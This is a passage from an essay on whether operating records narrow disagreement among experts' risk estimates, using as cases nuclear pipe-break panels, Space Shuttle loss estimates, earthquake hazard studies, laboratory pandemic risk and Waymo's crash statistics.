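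Eight events rule out most of the rates people might otherwise have disagreed about. By the usual Poisson calculation, a count of eight is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0014 and 0.0063 a year, so the highest plausible rate is less than five times the lowest.

The engineers no longer agreed when it came to accidents in which several tubes rupture at once. The worst leak in Sallaberry and colleagues' list of tube ruptures, at the Ginna plant in New York State, was about 2,900 litres a minute, half the threshold for category 2. A tube accident would normally have to involve more than one tube to reach that threshold, and every recorded accident involved only one.

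To estimate how often several tubes burst together, a panellist has to judge whether one bursting tube would damage its neighbours, or whether a common fault could weaken many tubes until the same shock broke them all. At the third meeting, somebody was concerned that not everyone had considered this properly, and the organisers added questions about it. Parts other than pipes, including the tubes, account for about 80% of the group's mean frequency for category 2. The count of single ruptures had settled how often a first tube bursts, but not how likely others are to follow.

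### The data or the anchor?

The panellists may have agreed because they were all given the same estimate. They did not each count ruptures themselves, but received a base case for the tubes, calculated from four ruptures between 1987 and 2002, which put the rate at 0.0035 a year. The mean of their own estimates was 0.0037, within 6% of the base case.

People asked for a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The organisers warned the panel about it during training. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, a new answer format and a list of examples cut the median probability of extinction by a factor of 750,000, which shows how strong such effects can be. The panellists had good reason to stay near the tube estimate because it was based on a real count, but some would probably have stayed near a wrong number too.

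The base cases also differed in a way that makes the comparison between small and large breaks less clean. For tubes, the panel received a single estimate. For pipes, it received up to four, and they disagreed. Bengt Lydell, who worked from records, and David Harris, who used a computer model, both analysed the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor. Their estimates, as Sallaberry and colleagues report them, were:

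| Category | Lydell, per year | Harris, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 31 million | 18 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 26 billion | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 in 61 million | 1 in 910 billion | 15,000 |

Experts who anchored on Lydell's figures would give estimates far from those of experts who anchored on Harris's, and the gap would grow with the size of the break. So anchoring alone could produce a pattern like the panel's, with close agreement about tubes and wide disagreement about large pipes.

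Field data still matters, because the lack of it is a large part of why the base cases disagreed. For the smallest breaks, the two analysts who worked from records were always within a factor of ten of each other, though their estimates were not fully independent because one used a database that contained all of the other's information. The two modellers differed by seven orders of magnitude in one case, a nozzle with a protective metal sleeve. Harris had assumed that the sleeve had failed, as it usually has when such nozzles crack, while the other modeller, Vic Chapman, had assumed it was intact. When Harris also assumed an intact sleeve, they still differed by three orders of magnitude.

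Even the base cases that started from records relied on judgement for large breaks. William Galyean started from a record of no pipe breaks in about 2,600 reactor-years and estimated a rate of about 1 in 5,300 a year for the smallest size. He then assumed that breaks in each larger category were about a third as frequent as in the one before. Earlier research supports that assumption, but there were no recorded breaks to confirm it.

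The panel departed from the record when it had a reason to. For small breaks other than tube ruptures, the recorded rate in pressurised-water reactors was 0.0004 a year, and the panel's mean was 0.0019, about five times higher. The panellists expected more failures because a form of stress corrosion had recently begun to crack certain nickel alloys in these plants. The higher estimate is evidence that they were not simply copying the record, but they may still have been following a base case. One panellist had modelled this cracking in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel and estimated the frequency of a small break there at 0.0023 a year.

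Another possible explanation is that people agree more about frequent events than about rare ones, whether or not they have data. Small breaks are both more frequent and better documented, so comparing break sizes within one type of reactor can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of data. Comparing reactor types helps a little. The group's mean was almost the same for the smallest breaks in boiling-water reactors (0.00065 a year) as for category 2 breaks in pressurised-water reactors (0.00064). Yet the highest and lowest medians differed by a factor of 30 in the first case and by at least 1,000 in the second, so rarity alone can't explain the difference in agreement.

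The difference is that NRC could estimate the first frequency from reported events, whereas nobody had seen an event of the second kind. This is only one comparison, and the boiling-water record contains very few events. A proper experiment would have withheld the tube estimate from half the panel, or given them a false one, and would also have supplied a single estimate for large breaks.

### How to average a disagreement

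A regulator needs one number from the panel, and when experts disagree by orders of magnitude, the method of averaging can matter more than what any of them think. Suppose three experts answer 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three:

**(0.1 + 0.001 + 0.00001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.034**

The geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

**(0.1 × 0.001 × 0.00001)^(1/3) = 0.001**

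The arithmetic mean is 34 times higher than the geometric mean, and nearly all of it comes from the first expert's answer. The geometric mean averages the answers on a logarithmic scale and here equals the middle one, but it is sensitive to very low answers. If the third expert changed 0.00001 to 0.00000000001, the geometric mean would fall a hundredfold, to 0.00001, and the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

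The NRC compared methods of combining the panel's answers. Arithmetic averaging and a method that combines the panellists' whole probability distributions both gave significantly higher means and upper limits than geometric averaging. The choice of method affected the group's results more than any other choice the analysts tested, including how to correct for overconfidence.

The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means grows as the experts' answers spread out. If nine answers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 8, the width of the panel's range for the smallest breaks, the arithmetic mean is about 24% higher than the geometric mean. If they are evenly spaced over a factor of ten million, the arithmetic mean is about 400 times the geometric mean.

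NRC used the geometric mean for its main results because it was close to the panel's median and no single extreme answer dominated it. That is reasonable for describing what the panel as a whole thought, but less clearly right for deciding how much emergency cooling a reactor needs. Someone who thinks each of the three experts above is equally likely to be right should put the probability at 0.034, because there is a one in three chance that the most worried expert is right.

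The study did not recommend a single set of figures for every use. The staff considered all the sets when they chose a break size for the proposed rule. The NRC abandoned that rule in 2016 and returned to the idea in 2024, partly to let plants use more highly enriched fuel.

### Twenty more years of experience

The revived proposal led to the re-examination by Sallaberry and colleagues, published in February 2025, which added operating experience from 2005 to mid-2024. Lydell co-wrote it, so it is not a wholly independent check on the panel.

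The tubes ruptured less often than the panel had expected. The updated list contains no ruptures anywhere in the world after 2002. American pressurised-water reactors ran for about 1,120 reactor-years from 2005 to 2024, and the panel's rate of 0.0037 per reactor-year implies about four ruptures in that time. If that rate had still applied, the chance of seeing none would have been less than 2%. The panel expected the smallest breaks as a whole to become about 30% less frequent as plants aged from 25 to 40 years, but even with a 30% lower rate, the chance of seeing no tube ruptures would have been only about 5%.

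The improvement most likely came from changes in equipment. Most plants have replaced their steam generators, and the new tubes use an alloy that resists cracking better. The panel's agreed rate matched the old record, but much of that record came from tubes no longer in use.

For large breaks (categories 4 to 6), the new estimates are at least ten times lower than the panel's. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to better alloys, changes in water chemistry, treatments that reduce stress in welds, and more inspections. Their main method multiplies the rate of precursors, meaning cracks and leaks that need repair, by the probability that a precursor leads to a break. They used the new field data to update only the precursor rate.

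The analysts estimated the probability that a precursor leads to a break by dividing the 2008 panel's break frequencies by the precursor rates of the time, and assumed that the results still held. If two panellists had differed a thousandfold about how often a crack becomes a large break, they would still differ by as much after twenty years of counting cracks. A tenfold lower estimate therefore doesn't mean that experience has confirmed the panel's view of large breaks, or that the panellists would now agree.

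In boiling-water reactors, the number of precursors recorded in larger pipes fell from 648 in 988 reactor-years to 28 in 651, a 15-fold fall in the rate. In pressurised-water reactors, the number rose from two to eight, although the second period was shorter. More inspections find more cracks, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the pipes were getting worse, but it makes a tenfold reduction harder to infer directly from the counts.

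Estimates of how often the weld between the reactor vessel and the hot-water pipe fails depend heavily on the definition of failure and the prior. Up to 2004, Westinghouse-design plants worldwide had one crack that went all the way through such a weld, in 7,163 weld-years. From 2005, the American plants of this design had none in 3,371 weld-years. At the old rate, there was a 62% chance of seeing none, so the new record is weak evidence of improvement. Pooling the two records gives one crack in 10,534 weld-years, a rate about a third lower than before. The published update is one in 78,000 weld-years, an 11-fold fall, most of which seems to come from the choice of prior. The update did not count six cracks that inspectors found partway through these welds in American plants between 2005 and 2009, none deeper than a quarter of the wall.

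A newer computer model provides a check that does not use the panel's probabilities. For the smallest breaks in the pipe that connects the hot-water pipe to the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, the model gave about twice the frequency that the experience-based method did. For one pipe in a boiling-water reactor, it gave about 400 times the frequency. Sallaberry and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the model assumed heavier loads and no treatment to prevent cracking.

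Operating experience could directly test the probability that a precursor leads to a break, but only for small breaks. Worldwide records from 1970 to 2024 contain 1,422 precursors in reactor pipes wider than six inches, and no breaks of even the smallest category. For the welds in the base cases, the published results imply that about 1 in 700 precursors leads to such a break. At that rate, 1,422 precursors would produce about two breaks on average, with a 14% chance of none, so the record is compatible with the 1 in 700 estimate.

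The implied probability that a precursor leads to a category 4 break is about 1 in 18,000. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher probability with 95% confidence would require about 53,000 precursors without such a break. At the average rate since 1970, that many precursors would take about 2,000 years to accumulate, and longer if plants keep getting better at preventing cracks.

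## Spacecraft, earthquakes and laboratory escapes

Nobody can yet check the pipe-break panel's estimates for large breaks, because no large break has ever happened. Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk can be checked against its 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, in which NASA lost two vehicles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven.

### Estimates before Challenger

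The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Experts A and B disagreed by the same amount about the chemical plant. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

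Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The count included many early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per rocket would mean losing about one flight in 50 to the boosters alone.

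NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This is partly reasonable, since engineers do take more care over a crewed vehicle. But Feynman had already allowed for extra care, and the managers' figure for the chance of failure was still 2,000 times lower than 1 in 50.

The main engines are a harder case for the idea that field data bring people together. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times. Yet the estimates of the chance that they would fail on a mission were:

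| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Two groups of engineers differed by a factor of 33, so the disagreement wasn't purely between engineers and managers. The full range of estimates spans at least three orders of magnitude.

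One reason is that engineers had fixed many of the faults they found, so people could disagree about how much to discount the old failures. Thirteen of the 16 came in the first half of the running time and only three in the second. Feynman guessed at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess amounts to at least one surprise per 500 engine-missions. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, and he concluded that nobody could justify an estimate below 1 in 500 per flight, even before counting the known faults that engineers hadn't fixed.

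People could also disagree about what counted as a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. About two-thirds of the Shuttle blade sets that ran for the equivalent of more than 1,375 seconds at full power had cracks. NASA later argued that only a complete fracture should count, because inspectors could find a crack before it grew that far. Under that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that the argument might be right, but the record had improved because the definition changed, not because anyone had run more tests.

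The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 may not have been their real estimate. Feynman suspected that NASA exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability, though he left open whether the audience was inside or outside the agency. If the managers were stating a target, or saying what they thought Congress wanted to hear, then some of the spread in the estimates did not reflect disagreement among experts.

### Warnings that NASA counted

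The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger's last launch. Those flights were almost no help in choosing between the engineers' estimate of the risk per flight, 1 in 100, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% on the engineers' figure and nearly 100% on the managers'. After the loss on the 25th flight, the record was almost 800 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. For the final record of two losses in 135 flights, that ratio is about 260,000.

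But NASA had better evidence than a count of safe flights, because both accidents had precursors. Challenger broke up after a seal failed in a joint of one booster. The *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with gas leaking past these seals on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. On one of those flights, hot gas eroded a rubber sealing ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three".

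Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. The rings weren't supposed to erode either. The amount of erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so nobody could rule out erosion three times worse on the next flight. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but it was a fit to scattered data, and some of the data points were at twice the fitted value.

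The precursor to the Columbia accident was insulating foam coming off the Shuttle's external tank during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), cameras recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. The original specification did not allow such debris, but as Shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem to fix between flights. After a large piece came off in 1992, one office classed the damage as an "accepted flight risk" and another decided it wasn't a safety issue.

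The piece of foam that fatally damaged Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a thick wedge of foam near one of the struts that attached the Shuttle to its tank. Among the 71 earlier flights with good enough pictures, the board found six on which foam had come off the same place. NASA had missed two of the six until the board asked it to look through the old images. The last of these six flights launched three months before Columbia's final launch, and managers decided to keep flying while engineers looked for the cause.

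The flights gave reasonable counts of how often each precursor occurred. For the other factor in the accident rate, the probability that a precursor would end in a loss, they gave only a series of survivals. If a precursor leads to a loss with probability c, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − c)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the highest c that the record fails to rule out with 95% confidence:

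| | Booster seals, before Challenger | Left bipod foam, before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with the precursor | 14 of 24 | 6 of 71 |
| Highest probability of loss not ruled out, given the precursor | 19% | 39% |
| Highest risk per flight not ruled out | 1 in 9 | 1 in 30 |

The calculation treats all leaks and all pieces of foam as alike, though they differed. One missing piece of foam measured one inch by three, and another measured 26 by ten. Even on this generous assumption, 14 survivals were compatible both with seals that would destroy one Shuttle in nine and with seals that would never destroy one. The managers took each safe landing as evidence that the vehicle could tolerate the damage, while Feynman took each damaged ring as evidence that the design had failed, much as the two engineers drew opposite lessons from one near miss.

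### What the accidents taught and what the parts taught

After Challenger, the National Research Council urged NASA to use probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies the ways a system can fail and combines the probabilities of the individual faults. NASA was slow to adopt it. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), an audit for Congress, reports that a contractor produced the first assessment of a complete mission in 1995, with a median estimate of 1 in 145 for the probability of a catastrophic failure. Some of the NASA staff who reviewed it wanted more actual failure data and less expert opinion. NASA also argued that the method suited nuclear regulators better, because they could draw on failure rates from hundreds of plants. NASA's own databases were missing important information from thousands of entries.

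The later estimates rose and then fell. A 1998 assessment put the risk at 1 in 234. In 2006, after Columbia, NASA's estimate was 1 in 67. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues lowered it to 1 in 85 (90% range 1 in 59 to 1 in 123), mainly because of safety improvements made after the accident.

The analysts considered their estimate of 1 in 85 consistent with the flight record, which then stood at two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. It is, but the test is weak, because by the usual Poisson calculation two losses in 129 flights fit any constant risk between about 1 in 530 and 1 in 18. The analysts also knew about both accidents when they built the model. The record covers every version of the Shuttle since 1981, while the estimate applies only to the vehicle as it was in 2009.

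Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the modern model to recalculate how risky the Shuttle had been at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) reproduce the results in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The recalculated risk of losing the crew on the first flight was 1 in 12, over 8,000 times the managers' figure and eight times that of Feynman's engineers.

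With a 1 in 12 risk of loss per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was only 12%, so NASA's safe record before Challenger was partly luck. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. In 1998 NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, which unexpectedly led to more debris strikes and raised the risk by about 80%. The official estimate that year was 1 in 234, the lowest of the later official figures. Changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

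A slide in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA workshop presentation (Boyer, 2017), shows the same kind of curve for an unnamed 30-year programme. The risk falls from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 90, dropping only after something fails and engineers fix it.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out whether NASA could have estimated the risk well without the accidents. They took the retrospective model and replaced its probabilities for booster failure and debris strikes with modern ones, as if neither accident had revealed the danger. Just before Challenger's last launch, the actual risk was about five times what such an assessment would have given. If the actual risk was still near 1 in 12, a careful analyst would have estimated it at about 1 in 60, a serious error but a far smaller one than the managers made.

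This may make the method look better than it is, because the model also includes 30 years of data on everything else. An analyst in 1985 would have had data from fewer flights and worse estimates for many of the parts.

Still, NASA does seem to have learned a good deal from studying the parts. The largest risk in the 2009 assessment was a strike by micrometeoroids or orbital debris, at 1 in 277, almost a third of the total. Catastrophic engine failure came next, at 1 in 652. Neither ever destroyed a Shuttle, so these figures had to come from tests, component records and models of impact damage. The engine figure is close to Feynman's rough limit of 1 in 500. It is also 15 times as high as Rocketdyne's old estimate, even though engineers had two more decades to improve the engines.

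Records of parts are much less informative about how one part damages another. Leaking gas from a booster struck Challenger's fuel tank, and foam from Columbia's tank struck its wing. Testing boosters, tanks and wings separately would tend to miss both problems. In a simpler example from Boyer, two valves each fail one time in 1,000, so the chance that both fail is one in a million if the failures are independent. If 4.7% of valve failures have a cause that disables both, the chance is about 1 in 21,000, which is 48 times higher. The 4.7% matters more than the valve's own failure rate, but the Shuttle programme seldom had enough failures to estimate such percentages. Its analysts took most of them from a generic source written for nuclear plants.

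Benjamin and colleagues looked for similar underestimates elsewhere. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two risks hardly differed for the Delta rocket, because its designers had replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor, Thor, which lost five of its first ten launches. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but the world's reactors had core melts at about four times that rate, or ten times counting only the early years. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have removed many of the early faults.

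On this evidence, analysts could usually make the calculated risk of a new system more accurate by multiplying it by three to ten. But this correction only suits estimates calculated carefully from the risks of individual parts. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' figure by ten would have given 1 in 10,000, which was still far too low.

NASA's stated risk changed by three orders of magnitude, but these assessments are successive official figures, and none is a survey of what individual engineers and managers believed. They therefore don't show how far the people behind the 1986 estimates changed their minds, or whether they came to agree.

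### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Experts narrowed a large disagreement about earthquake hazards at American nuclear sites without evidence from an accident. An earthquake hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given amount. To do this, experts have to work out where earthquakes can start, how often each place produces earthquakes of each size, and how much the shaking weakens on its way to the site. This takes a lot of judgement in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare and geologists often can't match the recorded ones to a known fault.

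In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did the exercise for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute did it for the power companies. They had much the same earthquake records but produced very different hazard estimates, and Livermore's means were generally higher. The medians were closer together than the means, which helps show what had gone wrong.

A single very high answer raises a mean far more than a median. At Livermore, one expert's model predicted much stronger ground shaking than the others' and raised the mean. Without that expert, the mean would have been much lower and the median almost the same.

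The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which reported in 1997. It attributed much of the trouble to how the studies had questioned experts and combined their answers, rather than to seismology. Livermore had mostly asked individuals for their own opinions, while the Electric Power Research Institute had organised its earth scientists into teams, which discussed the evidence in workshops before they answered.

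The committee's procedure gives experts distinct roles. In the workshops, proponents argue for particular models and others supply data. Evaluators must set aside their own favourite and describe, with weights, the whole range of views that informed specialists would hold after seeing the same evidence. A technical integrator takes responsibility for the combined result, and peer reviewers watch from the start instead of reading a finished report. An expert with an unusual model must defend it in front of people who know the data. If the model holds up, it stays in with a considered weight, whereas a simple average would give it the same weight as the others. The procedure has four levels of effort, with the most demanding meant for contentious questions with a lot at stake.

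Some of the narrowing came before this procedure. Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, using better questions, and its revised hazard estimates were lower and closer to the other study's. In 2012, the sponsors of the two rival studies published a joint model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, using the new procedure. A joint model leaves no separate results to compare, so a stronger test would be to have two separate teams assess the same site under the committee's rules and compare their answers.

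The procedure doesn't guarantee a narrow range either. Swiss nuclear operators used its most demanding level for their own sites and got higher hazard estimates than before, with very wide uncertainty. They then paid for a follow-up study with more local measurements. The procedure may have worked as intended, if earlier studies had been too confident. But nobody can say whether the new estimates are more accurate, because the severe shaking that matters most for reactors is too rare at any one site to measure how often it happens.

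### From an infected worker to a pandemic

In 2011 virologists, including Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Supporters hoped the work would help identify dangerous strains in nature, but critics feared that an infected laboratory worker might start a pandemic. The two sides' published estimates of that risk differ by many orders of magnitude.

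In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health specialist Thomas Inglesby started from the recorded rate of accidental infections per year of work in high-security American laboratories. They multiplied it by the probability that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission, which they took from models of epidemics. In his 2015 reply, Fouchier also started from recorded infections, but objected that they involved other microbes and other laboratories. His staff handled the virus in sealed cabinets, had vaccines and antiviral drugs, and would go into quarantine after a possible exposure. He lowered his estimate greatly for these precautions and arrived at a tiny risk.

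Lining the two arguments up shows where they part. The numbers here are invented, and much rounder than the real ones:

| Step | Critic | Defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections per laboratory-year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of that rate that applies to this virus and laboratory | All of it | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
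| Pandemics per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 100,000 |

The two people agree about the count, but their estimates of the pandemic risk differ by five orders of magnitude. Two of those orders of magnitude come from the second row, where they disagree about whether the record applies at all. NASA's managers also argued that a record didn't apply when they set aside the record of uncrewed rockets. Fouchier had a stronger case, because he could name the precautions that made his laboratory different. But naming precautions doesn't show how much they reduce infections.

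Multiplying the failure rates of separate precautions can also understate the risk. If drugs and quarantine each stop nine in ten infections from spreading, together they stop 99 in 100, but only if they fail independently. A worker who doesn't notice the exposure, or who mistakes a fever for a cold and doesn't report it, gets neither drugs nor quarantine. Boyer's two valves raise the same problem, but there is even less data on how often these safeguards fail together.

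The critic's last step is also uncertain. Outbreak models depend on how easily the virus spreads between people, and spread between ferrets is only a rough guide to that. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, workers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and in Beijing it passed to other people before the authorities contained it. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from around 1950 that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. So the later steps are possible, but so few cases, all with other viruses, are consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

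Challenger narrowed the dispute over the Shuttle's risk, but it's hard to see what could do the same here. A Shuttle flight tested every step at once, and when a flight failed, investigators could trace the failure back through those steps. The equivalent here would be a pandemic. A procedure like the earthquake committee's might help with the second row of the table, because both sides would have to say which infections belong in the record and why. Laboratories could also test workers' blood regularly to catch unnoticed infections, and run drills to see how quickly people report an exposure. The disagreement in the last row would remain, because no one can ethically infect people with the altered virus to find out how well it spreads.

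## Self-driving cars: an AI system with a long accident record

Unlike with an altered virus, every step of a self-driving car's failure happens on public roads, where people can count the results. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that operate automated vehicles to report their crashes, including many that human drivers would never report to the police. Companies don't have to report mileage, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its own, so its fleet probably has the best-measured accident record of any AI system.

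### 300 million miles without a death

A decade ago, a useful accident record for self-driving cars seemed unattainable. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to travel in ordinary traffic to demonstrate their safety. Deaths are so rare per mile that safety against them is hard to demonstrate. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

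If human drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier. A single death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles.

Showing that the cars are *safer* takes much longer if the improvement is modest. Suppose they cause 20% fewer deaths. Over 7.7 billion miles, human drivers would cause 77 deaths and the cars about 62. Chance can easily move a count of 62 by 15 in either direction, so we could only start to distinguish the improvement from chance after about 7.7 billion miles.

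Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating that self-driving cars are reliable could take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of driving, which would take the fleets of the time tens to hundreds of years. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock told reporters that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Some safety engineers thought deaths were the wrong thing to count. Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead in a mailing list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, because seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing people when no human is driving. A million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Another engineer in the thread, Squair (2016), would have been comfortable after a couple of months of realistic road trials.

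Of the terms in the precursor identity, a million miles of driving is enough to measure only the crash rate, not the probability that a crash kills someone. Bishop's shortcut works if crashes involving self-driving cars are no deadlier than other crashes, but nobody could check that in 2016.

Nobody starts from total ignorance about a car's safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post to the same list, a researcher who had reworked the RAND calculation with colleagues pointed out that developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road. The miles it then drives only add to whatever confidence those precautions justify, so priors still matter.

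### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is about 200 times what any developer had logged in 2016. The rates below are per million miles:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% range) | Human benchmark | Difference |
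|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the ranges are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and is weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

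The top of the range is only a third higher than the bottom for injury crashes, but 14 times the bottom for serious injuries and deaths. Even the top of that wider range is far below the human rate.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar result for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using crashes up to the end of 2024. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. Only 22% met this standard. These crashes included 64 involving driverless Waymos in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

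The mix of crash types changed too. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where its benchmark predicts 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 reported against 169 predicted, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the data that Teoh and colleagues studied, it was usually the other car that ran into the Waymo.

More miles have also settled some questions that the IIHS study left open. The study found three police-reportable crashes between Waymos and cyclists. That rate was 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

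Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting a two-car crash once for each car. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and a 33% chance of having none.

Waymo still doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths. It says it has not driven far enough to compare them. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after a passing car hit them and drove off.

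Any fatal crashes would be among Waymo's three worst, so there were at most three, not counting crashes for which Waymo couldn't get a police report. The human rate in the IIHS study implies about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. At that rate, the chance of seeing so few would be about 2% if only one of the three was fatal, and 15% if all three were. The strength of the evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than humans therefore depends on the outcomes of two crashes. Even if exactly one crash was fatal, the 95% range for Waymo's rate would be about 0.01 to 2.1 per 100 million miles, a factor of 220.

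The record gives some support to Bishop's shortcut. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes caused a serious injury or death, compared with 5.6% in the human benchmark. Waymo's figure is based on only three crashes, but there is no sign so far that Waymo has had fewer minor crashes but more severe ones.

### Which human drivers?

People who accept these counts can still disagree about what to compare them with. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Teoh and colleagues instead left out the Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. They may have left out too few, since the records show police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they were confident a person would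 have reported.

Geography matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times Teoh and colleagues' figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method. Waymo's own fuller count for its cars, 0.67 per million miles, is still 47% below the lower benchmark.

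The choice of unit also affects the comparison. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo reports crashed vehicles, so comparing its figures with the 1.9 makes its cars look 1.7 times worse than they are.

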